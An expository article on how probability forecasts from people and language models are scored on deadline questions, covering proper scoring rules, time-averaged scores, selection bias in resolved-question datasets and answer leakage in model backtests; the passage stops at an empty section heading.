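# Eliciting AI probability judgments on questions that resolve in sharp jumps

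## Why the right probability drifts and then jumps

Probability forecasters answer questions about the future with a number. They might give a ceasefire by March a 30% chance, rather than call it "possible", and the number is later compared with what happened. These forecasts come from expert panels, from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and from public platforms such as Metaculus, which scores its participants. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also read the available news and state a probability.

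The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) describes the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) and I is the information available when the forecast is made, some time before the question resolves. The right probability therefore depends on when the forecast is made, and for many questions it changes even on days without news.

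### Deadlines and fixed dates

A fixed-date question is one where people know in advance roughly when the answer will come. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, give an example from Metaculus, "Will Republicans control the US Senate after the 2022 election?" A deadline question asks whether something will happen by a set date. It can resolve Yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. Of the 2,005 yes/no Metaculus questions that Hoga and Lehmann sorted, 775 had a fixed date, 798 could resolve early only as Yes, 197 could resolve early only as No, and 235 were ambiguous.

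One deadline question that jumped was whether Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be out by 31 January 2026. The prediction market Polymarket ran a contract on it. Earlier contracts with deadlines of 30 November and 31 December had expired without his removal, according to Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster*. The January contract briefly reached 24.5% on 17 December, a day after President Trump ordered a blockade on sanctioned oil tankers. It then fell to as low as 5.5%, according to *One Polymarket user made more than $400,000 in profits* (Rogelberg, 2026). US forces seized Maduro on 3 January. That night the price rose to about 50% and then two thirds, fell back below 40%, and jumped to 95.5% at around 4:20 a.m. A related contract spiked at the same minute, about when Trump announced the capture, according to *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's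 capture. Here's what happened* (Axios, 2026).

The forecast path is the series of probabilities that a forecaster states between a question's opening and its resolution. The jump is the sudden move to 0 or 1 when the outcome becomes known. In Caracas the jump took a few hours because the news leaked before it became official, but the mathematics below treats the jump as instantaneous.

### A 30% chance over 90 days

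Hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 90 days and its hazard is the same every day. The chance of getting through all 90 days without it is 0.7. The chance of getting through the last d days is then 0.7 raised to the power d/90, and the honest forecast with d days left is

p = 1 − 0.7^(d/90)

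The hazard is just under 0.4% a day. The table follows 1,000 independent questions of this kind. Its last two columns give the standing forecast's scores if the event then happens, and these scores are explained below.

| Days left | Honest forecast | Questions still open | Events still to come | Brier score if Yes | Log score if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30.0% | 1,000 | 300 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
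| 45 | 16.3% | 837 | 137 | 0.70 | −1.81 |
| 30 | 11.2% | 788 | 88 | 0.79 | −2.19 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 728 | 28 | 0.92 | −3.25 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 703 | 3 | 0.99 | −5.53 |

The chance of the event happening on any given day is the same in the last row as in the first. The probability that it happens before the deadline falls only because fewer days remain.

Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that today's forecast only has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, so a very likely small fall can balance a very unlikely large rise. Many people find a predictable downward drift suspicious, because it seems that a forecaster who knows tomorrow's number will almost certainly be lower should lower today's. Lewis quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a sane person's beliefs should wander at random, and that slow movement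 in a foreseeable direction is a sign of bad reasoning.

The example balances. On the first day the forecast is 30%. By the next day there is a 0.396% chance that the event has happened and the forecast is 100%, and a 99.604% chance that it has not and the forecast is 29.72%. The average is

0.00396 × 1 + 0.99604 × 0.2972 = 0.300

Halfway through, there is a 16.3% chance that the forecast will be 100% and an 83.7% chance that it will be 16.3%, so the average is still 30%. A forecaster who said 16% on day one to anticipate the drift would be wrong, because the right probability that day is 30%.

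Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Aldous (2013) explains in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that the probabilities of an event given a growing stock of information always form a martingale. The expected value at a later time still equals the current value when a rule decides when to look, provided the rule doesn't use future information. This is a theorem about ideal probabilities. Aldous treats the claim that market prices behave the same way as a hypothesis to test against data, since a price is only the point where willing buyers meet willing sellers.

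The right probability also depends on what information a person has. The Justice Department's indictment announcement, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, alleges that a US Army soldier made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified knowledge of the Maduro operation's timing. If so, a price of 5.5% may have been reasonable for the public while far too low for him.

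### Calibration and the two scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Under the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, which Hoga and Lehmann use, about 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% happen in the long run. The forecaster in the table is calibrated at every stage, since about 16.3% of the questions still open at the halfway mark resolve Yes, as do about 3.9% of those still open with ten days left. Hoga and Lehmann find that real human forecasts on deadline questions are too high. But someone who knows only that three in ten questions of some type resolve Yes can give 30% to all of them and be calibrated. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, which means probabilities that depart from the average as far as the evidence allows.

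A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The two most common scoring rules are both strictly proper. Here q is the stated probability, and x is the outcome, either 1 or 0.

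Brier score = (q − x)²

Log score = ln(q) if x = 1, and ln(1 − q) if x = 0

A lower Brier score is better, and those who train models use its negative as the reward. A higher log score is better, and the best possible value is zero. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, let p be the probability that the forecaster believes, and take the expected score of reporting q:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

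= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the reported probability q. The first is the squared difference between q and the probability p that the forecaster believes, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. For the log score, the expected value p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) has a single peak, also at q = p.

The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities, which is where forecasts on deadline questions sit in the weeks before the deadline. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A wrong forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and a wrong forecast of 99.9% scores −6.9, though the extra confidence would have added only 0.009 if the forecast had been right. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

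### Four per cent, and then it happens

Suppose that with about ten days left the forecaster says 4%, and the event happens the next morning. The forecast looks like a blunder because it gets a Brier score of 0.92 and a log score of −3.22, while someone who answers 50% to every question without reading it would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

Whether a low forecast just before an event was a mistake depends on the other questions in the same state. Of the 1,000 questions in the table, 728 are still open with ten days to go, and 28 of those events then happen. Those 28 are nearly a tenth of all the events in the set, and each happens when an honest forecaster is giving it a probability of 3.9% or less. A forecaster who never gave such a low probability shortly before an event would be giving probabilities that are too high. When the event doesn't happen, as is the case 96 times in 100, a forecast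 of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016 and a log score of −0.04.

If the true chance is 4%, a forecaster who says 20% to be safe worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0256, while one who rounds down to 1% worsens it by only 0.0009. The same rounding down lowers the expected log score by about 0.026, from −0.168 for an honest forecast. Both expected scores are best when the forecaster reports the true chance, but near the deadline the Brier score only very slightly penalises a forecaster who has drifted too close to zero.

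### Which paths are possible

Forecasters do not update continuously, so it helps to extend today's forecast into a conditional prediction curve. The curve gives the probability of Yes at each later time, given today's information and the fact that the question is still open. The column of honest forecasts in the table is an example. The post *Adjusting probabilities for the passage of time, using Squiggle* suggests that software could lower a standing forecast on a preset schedule and alert the forecaster when relevant news appears.

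The martingale property fixes the slope of the curve. Let a be the hazard of an event that settles the question as Yes, and b the hazard of one that settles it as No. The expected change has to be zero, so while neither happens the probability p must move at the rate

−a(1 − p) + bp

If a is 0.4% a day, b is zero and p is 30%, the probability falls by 0.28 percentage points a day, which matches the example. Questions also fall into three types under the formula.

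**By a date.** Nothing can settle the question as No before the deadline, so b is zero and the curve can only fall. Its shape depends on the hazard. If a project must pass several stages to succeed, the hazard rises with time, and the forecast changes little for weeks before dropping steeply. If a crisis is most dangerous at the start, the forecast falls steeply early on. Prices for several deadlines on one event let a reader work out the hazard that traders have in mind. Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* opened on 12 November 2026, the day Nvidia announced its chief executive's resignation. In mid-November it showed 5.8% for a return by 30 November, 10.8% by 31 December and 31% by the end of 2027. Taken at face value, these prices imply a 5.8% chance in the rest of November, 5.3% in December if he was still out, and only about 2% a month through 2027. Traders evidently thought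 that he would return soon or probably not at all. NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, before all three deadlines.

For the reverse question, whether a leader will still be in office on some date, a is zero and b is positive. The probability climbs while the leader remains in office and drops to zero if the leader leaves office before that date.

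**On a date.** Both hazards are zero until the scheduled day, so the forecast stays flat unless there is news. Lewis points out that even then, the forecast can be more likely to move one way than the other. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Because the forecaster expects Macron to win, the next piece of evidence will probably favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news would cut it to 54%. Those moves balance if good news is twice as likely as bad. The imbalance is smaller than in this example when news comes in many small pieces, each almost as likely to be bad as good. Aldous (2020), in *Bayesian Updating and the “Picture Becomes Clearer” Analogy*, draws such paths as jagged lines, like a stock chart, and compares them with a question about an earthquake before a deadline, where the probability declines smoothly and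 then jumps.

**One event before another.** Here a and b are both positive, and the curve can take any shape. If both hazards are constant, it stays flat at a/(a + b). If the hazard of Yes grows while that of No stays constant, the forecast may climb for months just because neither event has happened. Hoga and Lehmann describe a similar question, whether a named person will succeed a company's chief executive at the end of a term. The candidate's appointment could settle it as Yes at any time, and the candidate's death or a rival's appointment could settle it as No.

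### One outcome for a whole path

We can't check a particular path just by knowing the possible shapes, because we can't observe the hazard and each question resolves only once, to 0 or 1. One question on Hoga and Lehmann's list asked whether Joe Biden would announce before 15 July 2024 that he would not accept his party's nomination. He withdrew on 21 July, so the question resolved No. That counts against everyone who had given it a high probability, though it would have resolved Yes if the deadline had been one week later.

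Worse paths can also win. Imagine a second forecaster who says 30% on the first day of the 90-day example and then forgets about the question. Whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time, this forecaster has the better score on every day after the first. Or take someone who thought the chance was 15% from the start. A No shifts the odds between the two opening forecasts by a factor of only 1.2 in favour of 15%, and a Yes by a factor of 2 in favour of 30%. Scoring every day does not add much evidence, because all 90 scores hang on the same outcome. (Whether an average of daily scores remains proper is a separate matter.)

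The remedy is to use many more questions. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance, a crowd that says 90% for each, and an overconfident forecaster who says 99%. Nine happen, so the overconfident forecaster is closer than the crowd nine times out of ten, yet ends with the worse average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090. (Lewis prints double these figures because he sums over both outcomes.) Had the record stopped before the one miss, the overconfident forecaster would have looked better. Late in a deadline question, the score differences between forecasts are smaller and misses are even rarer. Telling a true 4% from a true 2% by counting outcomes, with a gap of two standard errors, takes nearly 400 independent questions that are all still open at that stage.

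## What proofs show about scores averaged over time

If a platform scored only the forecast standing when a question resolved, forecasters would do best by waiting for late news. For years, tournament researchers used a rule with a weaker form of this problem, averaging each person's daily Brier scores from their first forecast onward. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that this rule also rewards waiting, because someone who joins in the final week is scored only on the easiest days.

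Platforms therefore score forecasters over the whole time a question is open. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, forecasters collect points each day, so an early accurate forecast beats a late one, according to a forum comment by BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which makes the site's software. The days before a person's first forecast also need a score. Metaculus uses zero. Some researchers use the group's average score, but this still gives people a reason to wait, since the group's forecasts improve in the meantime. Schuler and colleagues prefer the score that a 50% forecast would get.

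How a score treats missing days affects research findings. Schuler and colleagues rescored forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters in a US intelligence tournament. The data covered 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from 2011 to 2015. Training in probability and working in teams were associated with slightly better plain Brier scores, but not with improvement on any score that filled in the missing days.

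### Why a daily average can be proper

Suppose that before a question opens, the platform fixes a positive weight for each day, and the weights may differ between days. On a day when the question is still open, the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. That day adds w(q − x)² to the total, where x is the outcome and w is the day's weight, which later events can't change. This is a Brier score times a constant, and q doesn't affect any other day's score, so the best choice is q = p. The same argument applies to every day, so reporting honestly every day gives the best expected total.

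A deadline question ends on an unpredictable day, but this alone does not make the sum of daily scores improper, because a forecaster who reports today already knows that the question is open today. Dividing the sum by the number of days the question lasted can make it improper. Pruss (2026), a philosopher, studied a similar sum for the accuracy of a person's beliefs over a lifetime. He proved that it is proper for a life of fixed length, and left open the case where the date of death is random.

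### Dividing by the days a question actually ran

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this division makes a proper score improper. The resulting score, which they call the participation-rate weighted Brier score, is a forecaster's average Brier score multiplied by the share of the question's life during which they had an active forecast. It is improper because the question's life ends when the question resolves. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, someone who forecast on all ten gets credit for 100% participation instead of 10%.

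In the proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question resolves No after 52 weeks. A forecaster reports a probability q for the first two weeks and 0 after that, when the event can no longer happen.

If the answer is Yes, those two weeks are the whole question and the score is (1 − q)². If the answer is No, they are two weeks out of 52 and the score is (2/52)q². The expected penalty is

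0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²

and it is smallest when

q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

A forecaster who knows that the chance is 10% therefore minimizes the expected penalty by saying 74%, which cuts it from 0.081 to 0.026. Overstating the chance helps because the first two weeks count 26 times as much if the answer is Yes.

More generally, let t be the true probability and i the share of the full period that the early stretch takes up. The best report is

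t / (t + (1 − t)i)

This is the same as multiplying the true odds by 1/i. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 26 to 9. The log score gives the same answer.

Sempere and Lawsen write the formula as t/(t + i), with the factor 1 − t folded into i. They apply it to an event with a 1% chance and an early stretch of one day in two years, and get 99.86%. That figure comes from entering 1% as 1 instead of 0.01; the correct result is about 88%. They are still right that the exaggeration can come arbitrarily close to certainty, since the best report approaches 100% as i shrinks.

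An event that can happen only at one moment is a special case, so we also apply the flawed score to the earlier 90-day question, with its 30% chance and constant hazard. If N is the number of days the question ends up running, the best report on any day is the expected value of x/N divided by the expected value of 1/N, both conditional on the question still being open.

| Days left | Honest forecast | Best report when the platform divides by actual days |
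|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30.0% | 70.8% |
| 45 | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the distortion comes early. If the event happened on the first day, that day's forecast would determine the whole score, but if the question resolved No, it would count for one day in 90. Averaging by the second instead of by the day would raise the opening forecast with the best expected score to about 89%. Training a model on such a score would push its opening forecasts up too.

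It is harder to tell whether the flaw has changed what people forecast. Sempere and Lawsen show the Good Judgment Open crowd's forecasts on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. They consider the early forecasts much too high, which is what the flaw would cause, though they doubt that anyone gamed the score on purpose. But Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts on deadline questions are also too high on Metaculus, which does not divide scores by the actual number of days. Forecasters who discount later rewards would produce the same pattern, so one steep curve is weak evidence that the scoring rule distorted the forecasts.

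### Did the flaw make extremizing look good?

Extremizing means pushing a crowd's combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, for example from 70% to 85%. The Good Judgment Project did this when it won the tournament run by the intelligence research agency IARPA. Sempere and Lawsen asked whether a flawed score could have made extremizing look better than it was.

In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening by the halfway point of a question and no chance afterwards. Here t is 0.6 and i is 0.5, so the best report for the first half under the flawed score is 75%. Moving from 60% to 75% lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.15 under that score, but raises it from 0.24 to 0.2625 under an ordinary Brier score.

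In their other example, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, if it hasn't happened already. The honest forecasts are 68%, 58%, 44% and 25%, and the extremized ones are 75%, 65%, 35% and 20%. The flawed score prefers the extremized path, with a penalty of 0.185 against 0.193, while a repaired score prefers the honest path, 0.154 against 0.158. (The paper prints 0.182 and 0.160 for the extremized path, but its formulas give 0.185 and 0.158.)

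The flaw favors extremizing only when the forecast is above 50%, because it rewards moving a forecast towards Yes, and extremizing moves forecasts below 50% towards No. In the four-day example, the whole gain comes from raising the first two forecasts, and lowering the last two makes the score worse even under the flawed rule. On a deadline question that opens at 20%, the flaw would have counted against extremizing.

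Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the extremizing research was small. In their examples, the advantage from the flaw is 10% to 20%. They cite Good Judgment's report that its superforecasters, the project's top performers, were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. BenRoesch also reported that basic extremizing improved the crowd's Brier score on Cultivate Labs' platforms, though he did not say how the company averaged that score over time.

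Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had learned of the flaw from an unpublished paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy, *Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions*. It had raised the flaw with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it.

### The repair and what it costs

Sempere and Lawsen's repair is to divide by the planned duration. In the two-week example, the early forecast then counts for 2/52 of the total whichever way the question resolves, and the expected penalty is

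(2/52) × [0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q²]

The bracket is an ordinary expected Brier score, so the best report is again 10%. With this score, reporting 74% instead of 10% raises the expected penalty from 0.0035 to 0.019. The proof above for fixed daily weights covers the general case, with each weight equal to one divided by the planned number of days.

The same repair amounts to filling in the remaining time with the known outcome. After an early Yes, the platform treats the forecast as 100% for the other 50 weeks, which adds a Brier score of zero for each week. Other values work too, as long as the forecaster's reports can't change them.

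The drawback is that forecasters get few points for being right about something that happens early. Metaculus' Baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and about 85 for a forecast of 90% on something that happens. Someone who held 90% on a 52-week question that resolved Yes after two weeks would get about 3 points. Sempere and Lawsen report that this surprised new users often enough for Metaculus to add an explanation to its FAQ.

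Under the repaired score, which divides by planned days, people who don't update do best by reporting something other than their honest initial forecast. The forecaster who gives one number for the 90-day question and never returns is scored on that number for the whole period, while the honest forecast falls from 30% to 0.4%. The best single number is then about 17%. Under the flawed score, which divides by actual days, it is 30%, because the average of a score that never changes is just that score, (q − x)². Dividing by planned days is therefore right for someone who updates every day, but dividing by actual days is harmless if they forecast only once.

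This matters for language models because an evaluator may ask a model for a probability only once. A spot score is then the safe choice, since it scores the single forecast from a time fixed in advance, without averaging it over the days that follow.

### What the platforms do

Metaculus follows the repaired rule. According to its scoring FAQ in September 2025, it averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, with a score of zero for any time after an early resolution. The FAQ gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve Yes at any time but No only in 2030, so without the rule a forecaster could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering the forecast later.

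A coin-flip forecast gets zero on Metaculus' Baseline score, whereas zero is a perfect Brier score. The empty days after an early resolution therefore move everyone's Metaculus average towards that of a coin-flip forecast, which makes good forecasters look less impressive but doesn't change which report is best. The terminology is confusing because Metaculus calls its rule "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same rule by advising platforms not to "truncate" the participation rate.

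*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula that Cultivate Labs used for Good Judgment Open. For each day, the formula subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days on which people could forecast the question. Subtracting the median forecaster's score doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the forecaster has little or no control over that score.

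According to Sempere and Lawsen, the count of days stopped when the question resolved, so the score had the flaw. These accounts are five and six years old, so the site may use a different rule now. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that the separate platform for its professional superforecasters did use a proper score.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

Metaculus explains its rule by saying it is necessary that each day carry the same weight, "or at least that the weights be decided in advance". *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the general result behind this, that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The report with the best expected score is then proportional to the true probability times the weight.

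For a yes/no question, let a Yes carry weight u and a No carry weight v. The best report is

ut / (ut + v(1 − t))

If t is strictly between 0 and 1, this equals t only when u = v. Setting u = 1 and v = i gives the formula for the flawed average. A weight that depends only on the calendar is the same for both outcomes, so it cancels.

In the extreme case, v = 0, forecasters are judged only on the events that happened, so the best report is always 100%. Lerch and colleagues show how badly this can mislead in a simulation with 10,000 draws of a random quantity. One forecaster knew the correct distribution for each draw, and another shifted that distribution upwards by a large fixed amount. Over all the draws, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the forecaster who always predicted something extreme scored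 better. People do much the same when they review a forecast of 4% only because the event occurred.

Philosophers debate a related question about whether accuracy can matter more in some possible worlds than in others. Levinstein claimed that no strictly proper score of a standard kind allows this, but Janda (2023) argues in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* that theories built on accuracy can still accommodate it.

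Platforms have a good deal of freedom in choosing calendar weights. Schuler and colleagues want later errors to count for more, because forecasting usually gets easier as information comes in. In their preferred version, an error on day 90 counts 90 times as much as an error on day 1. They report a proof that this score is strictly proper, and the same result follows from the argument above if the number of days is fixed, as it was in their simulations.

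Their formula, however, divides by the total weight of the days when the question could be forecast. If an early Yes reduces the number of those days, the rising weights make the flaw worse. The first 14 days carry about 0.16% of the weight in a 52-week question, but all of it in a question that ends after two weeks. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the best opening report would rise from 74% to almost 99%. A time-weighted score on deadline questions therefore needs a denominator computed from the scheduled close.

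Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, argues that the weights should fall over time instead. The proof for daily averages assumes that today's report doesn't affect the forecaster's later scores. Ban is concerned that this assumption can fail in prediction markets that reward traders for how much they improve on the previous price's score.

Ban imagines an expert who gets a clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. Two different clues are enough to work out the answer. If the expert reveals the first clue on Sunday, the public may have the answer by Monday, leaving the expert nothing to earn on Tuesday. The expert does better by hiding the first clue, even though the scoring rule is proper for any single report.

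Giving less weight to later predictions rewards people for reporting early. Ban proves that, under mild conditions, a steep enough discount makes people report honestly and promptly again, unless their clues are perfectly correlated, as they are in this extreme example. With either rising or falling weights, a forecaster who considers each day's score separately has no reason to misreport. Rising weights suit a researcher measuring skill, and falling weights suit a market meant to gather information quickly.

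### Scoring the whole curve

Another approach is to ask when the event will happen. The forecaster states a curve F(s), the probability that the event will have happened by each day s. For the 90-day question, the honest curve on the opening day is F(s) = 1 − 0.7^(s/90), which climbs from 0 to 30%. The score is then a sum of Brier scores, one for each day of the planned period:

Σ (F(s) − y(s))², for s = 1 to 90

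Here y(s) is 1 if the event has happened by day s, and 0 otherwise. If the event happens on day 10, y is 1 from then on, and the platform keeps scoring the original curve until day 90. Every day counts once, regardless of whether or when the event happens, so the score is proper. It also works for someone who forecasts only once, because the curve already accounts for time passing.

This is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, cut off at a fixed horizon. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, developed methods of this kind at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. One of their cases is a system that forecasts river heights for the next 168 hours. If the river doesn't reach the major flood level in that time, the forecasters know only that any major flood comes later. Statisticians call such an observation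 right-censored.

Taggart and colleagues also show that an improper score can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. They simulated 10,000 product failures and gave two forecasters identical information. One used the correct distribution, and the other systematically predicted failures too early. The forecaster with the correct distribution had the better continuous ranked probability score (0.495 versus 0.576, where lower is better). But an improper score, based on the probability density each forecaster gave to the actual failure time, ranked the forecaster who predicted failures too early first.

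Their results also bear on how to word a question. With a fixed horizon, a score can reward forecasters for honestly reporting their median date, or any other quantile. No corresponding score exists for the average date, because the average depends on how late the event might happen after the horizon.

Medical researchers face a harder version of this problem because patients leave studies at different times. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) finds that a common survival Brier score is strictly proper if every patient eventually has the event, but can become improper when the study ends first or when some patients never have it. The bias is towards underestimating survival, and so overstating the chance of the event. The flaw on forecasting platforms is in the same direction, and many of the events forecast there also never happen.

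*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes a repair similar to the planned-duration one. Its score is the ordinary Brier score for dates before a patient leaves the study and zero for dates after. This score is proper for the dates that researchers can observe. Rescaling it by the probability that a patient is still under observation gives the standard score in the field. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the standard score can stop being proper when the time of leaving depends on the patient's characteristics, and attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the weights used in the rescaling.

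Forecasting platforms also drop some questions, such as those whose wording turns out to be ambiguous. If they are more likely to drop a question when the answer is heading towards No, Yes is overrepresented among the remaining questions, and the report with the best expected score is too high, even on a platform that divides scores by the planned duration.

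## How question selection and timing can make a calibrated forecaster look biased

Researchers can produce the same surplus of Yes answers without dropping any questions, by collecting the ones that have already resolved. Suppose a platform opens 1,000 year-long deadline questions on one day, and each event has a 20% chance of happening within the year, at a constant hazard. After three months, about 54 questions have resolved Yes, since 1 − 0.8^0.25 is 5.4%, and none have resolved No.

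Anyone who downloads the resolved questions that day gets 54, all with the answer Yes. A forecaster who gave each of them 20%, the right probability, has an average Brier score of 0.64. A model trained on them earns the most reward by answering 100% every time. A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards matching the frequencies in the training data, and every answer in these data is Yes.

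Most real datasets mix old questions with new ones, so the error is smaller and harder to spot. Suppose the platform opens 1,000 of these questions a year at a steady pace, and a researcher collects the resolved ones after two years. All the first year's questions have reached their deadlines, and 200 resolved Yes and 800 resolved No. Of the second year's questions, 104 have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. Overall, 27.5% of the resolved questions resolved Yes, so an honest opening forecast of 20% looks too low, while a forecaster who exaggerated to 27.5% looks perfectly calibrated.

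Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of each one's timing. The forecasts looked too low at every collection date except the last, when all the scheduled dates had passed. Lehmann then collected forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions in August 2024. Of these, 35 had resolved early and had deadlines still to come, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Hoga and Lehmann, who found that human forecasts on deadline questions were too high, left out questions whose deadlines had not yet passed, because including them would have hidden part of that bias.

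The remedy is to keep a question only if its scheduled deadline fell before the collection date, which can mean a long wait. Lehmann gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. Researchers can't fairly hold that against the survey until 2038, when they can also include the areas that had no earthquakes. If the survey had published a probability for each year, researchers could already test the forecasts for the years that have passed.

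Filters can also have the opposite effect and make calibrated forecasts look too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of correlated errors in AI forecasts, used 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Its selection rules include a minimum of 20 forecasters but no condition on the scheduled deadline. One part of the study used 179 questions published before June 2022 that resolved after June 2023, which leaves out events that happened early. If a two-year question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes in the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance in the second, the correct opening forecast is 36%. But only 20% of the questions still open after a year go on to resolve Yes, so the opening forecast looks much too high when only those questions are counted. Either kind of filter may distort a calibration curve, though comparisons between forecasters on the same questions may still be valid.

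### Clues in backtests

Researchers often backtest models by giving them information up to some past date and asking about later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the question, the answer must be Yes, because a No couldn't be confirmed until 2040.

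A 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that questions with this kind of giveaway make up at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of a later one by Tao and colleagues. Paleka's group recommends keeping only questions where researchers could by now have verified any possible answer. For deadline questions, this is the same as Lehmann's rule.

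The problem is worse for questions that a model writes from news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset, by Dai and colleagues, includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which hardly anyone would ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on these questions without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market, it got only 55% and 59% right. Adding altered questions with the opposite answer helps, but the questions are still oddly specific.

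Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 training questions. They mostly avoided the all-Yes problem by asking who or what instead of whether. They also had a second model remove hints from the wording, and without that step training made the forecaster worse. But one of their sample questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and it exists because parliament confirmed someone that day. A forecaster who saw a 30% chance of a delay would have only 70% to divide among the candidates. Delays never happen in questions like this, so training would discourage the forecaster from allowing for them. This kind of data can teach a model which outcome is likely if an event happens, but not whether the event will happen in time.

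Writing the questions first and then waiting avoids the problem. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, with answers due by 31 December. When they resolved the questions in mid-January, 29% were Yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Selecting early Yeses can't explain that gap. They also noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within three months almost always resolved No. Anyone who had collected only the resolved questions in November would have missed most of those questions.

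Searches during a backtest can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. On a deadline question, leaks are likely to reveal a yes more often than a no, because an article can reveal that an event happened but few articles report that nothing did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. The paper used a second model to flag search results that revealed answers, then rescored its system as if it had no skill on the flagged questions. It concluded that leakage had no material effect on the system's performance. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search by using fixed monthly news archives.

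Models may contain information from after their stated cutoff dates, so Paleka and colleagues treat a model's release date as the only firm limit. By that standard, the Gemini 3 Pro result from Bosse and colleagues is less secure than their others. Google released the model after the October research was complete, so Bosse and colleagues gave it the saved research and a false date. Paleka and colleagues show only that these flaws could have inflated published results.

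### Counting back from resolution

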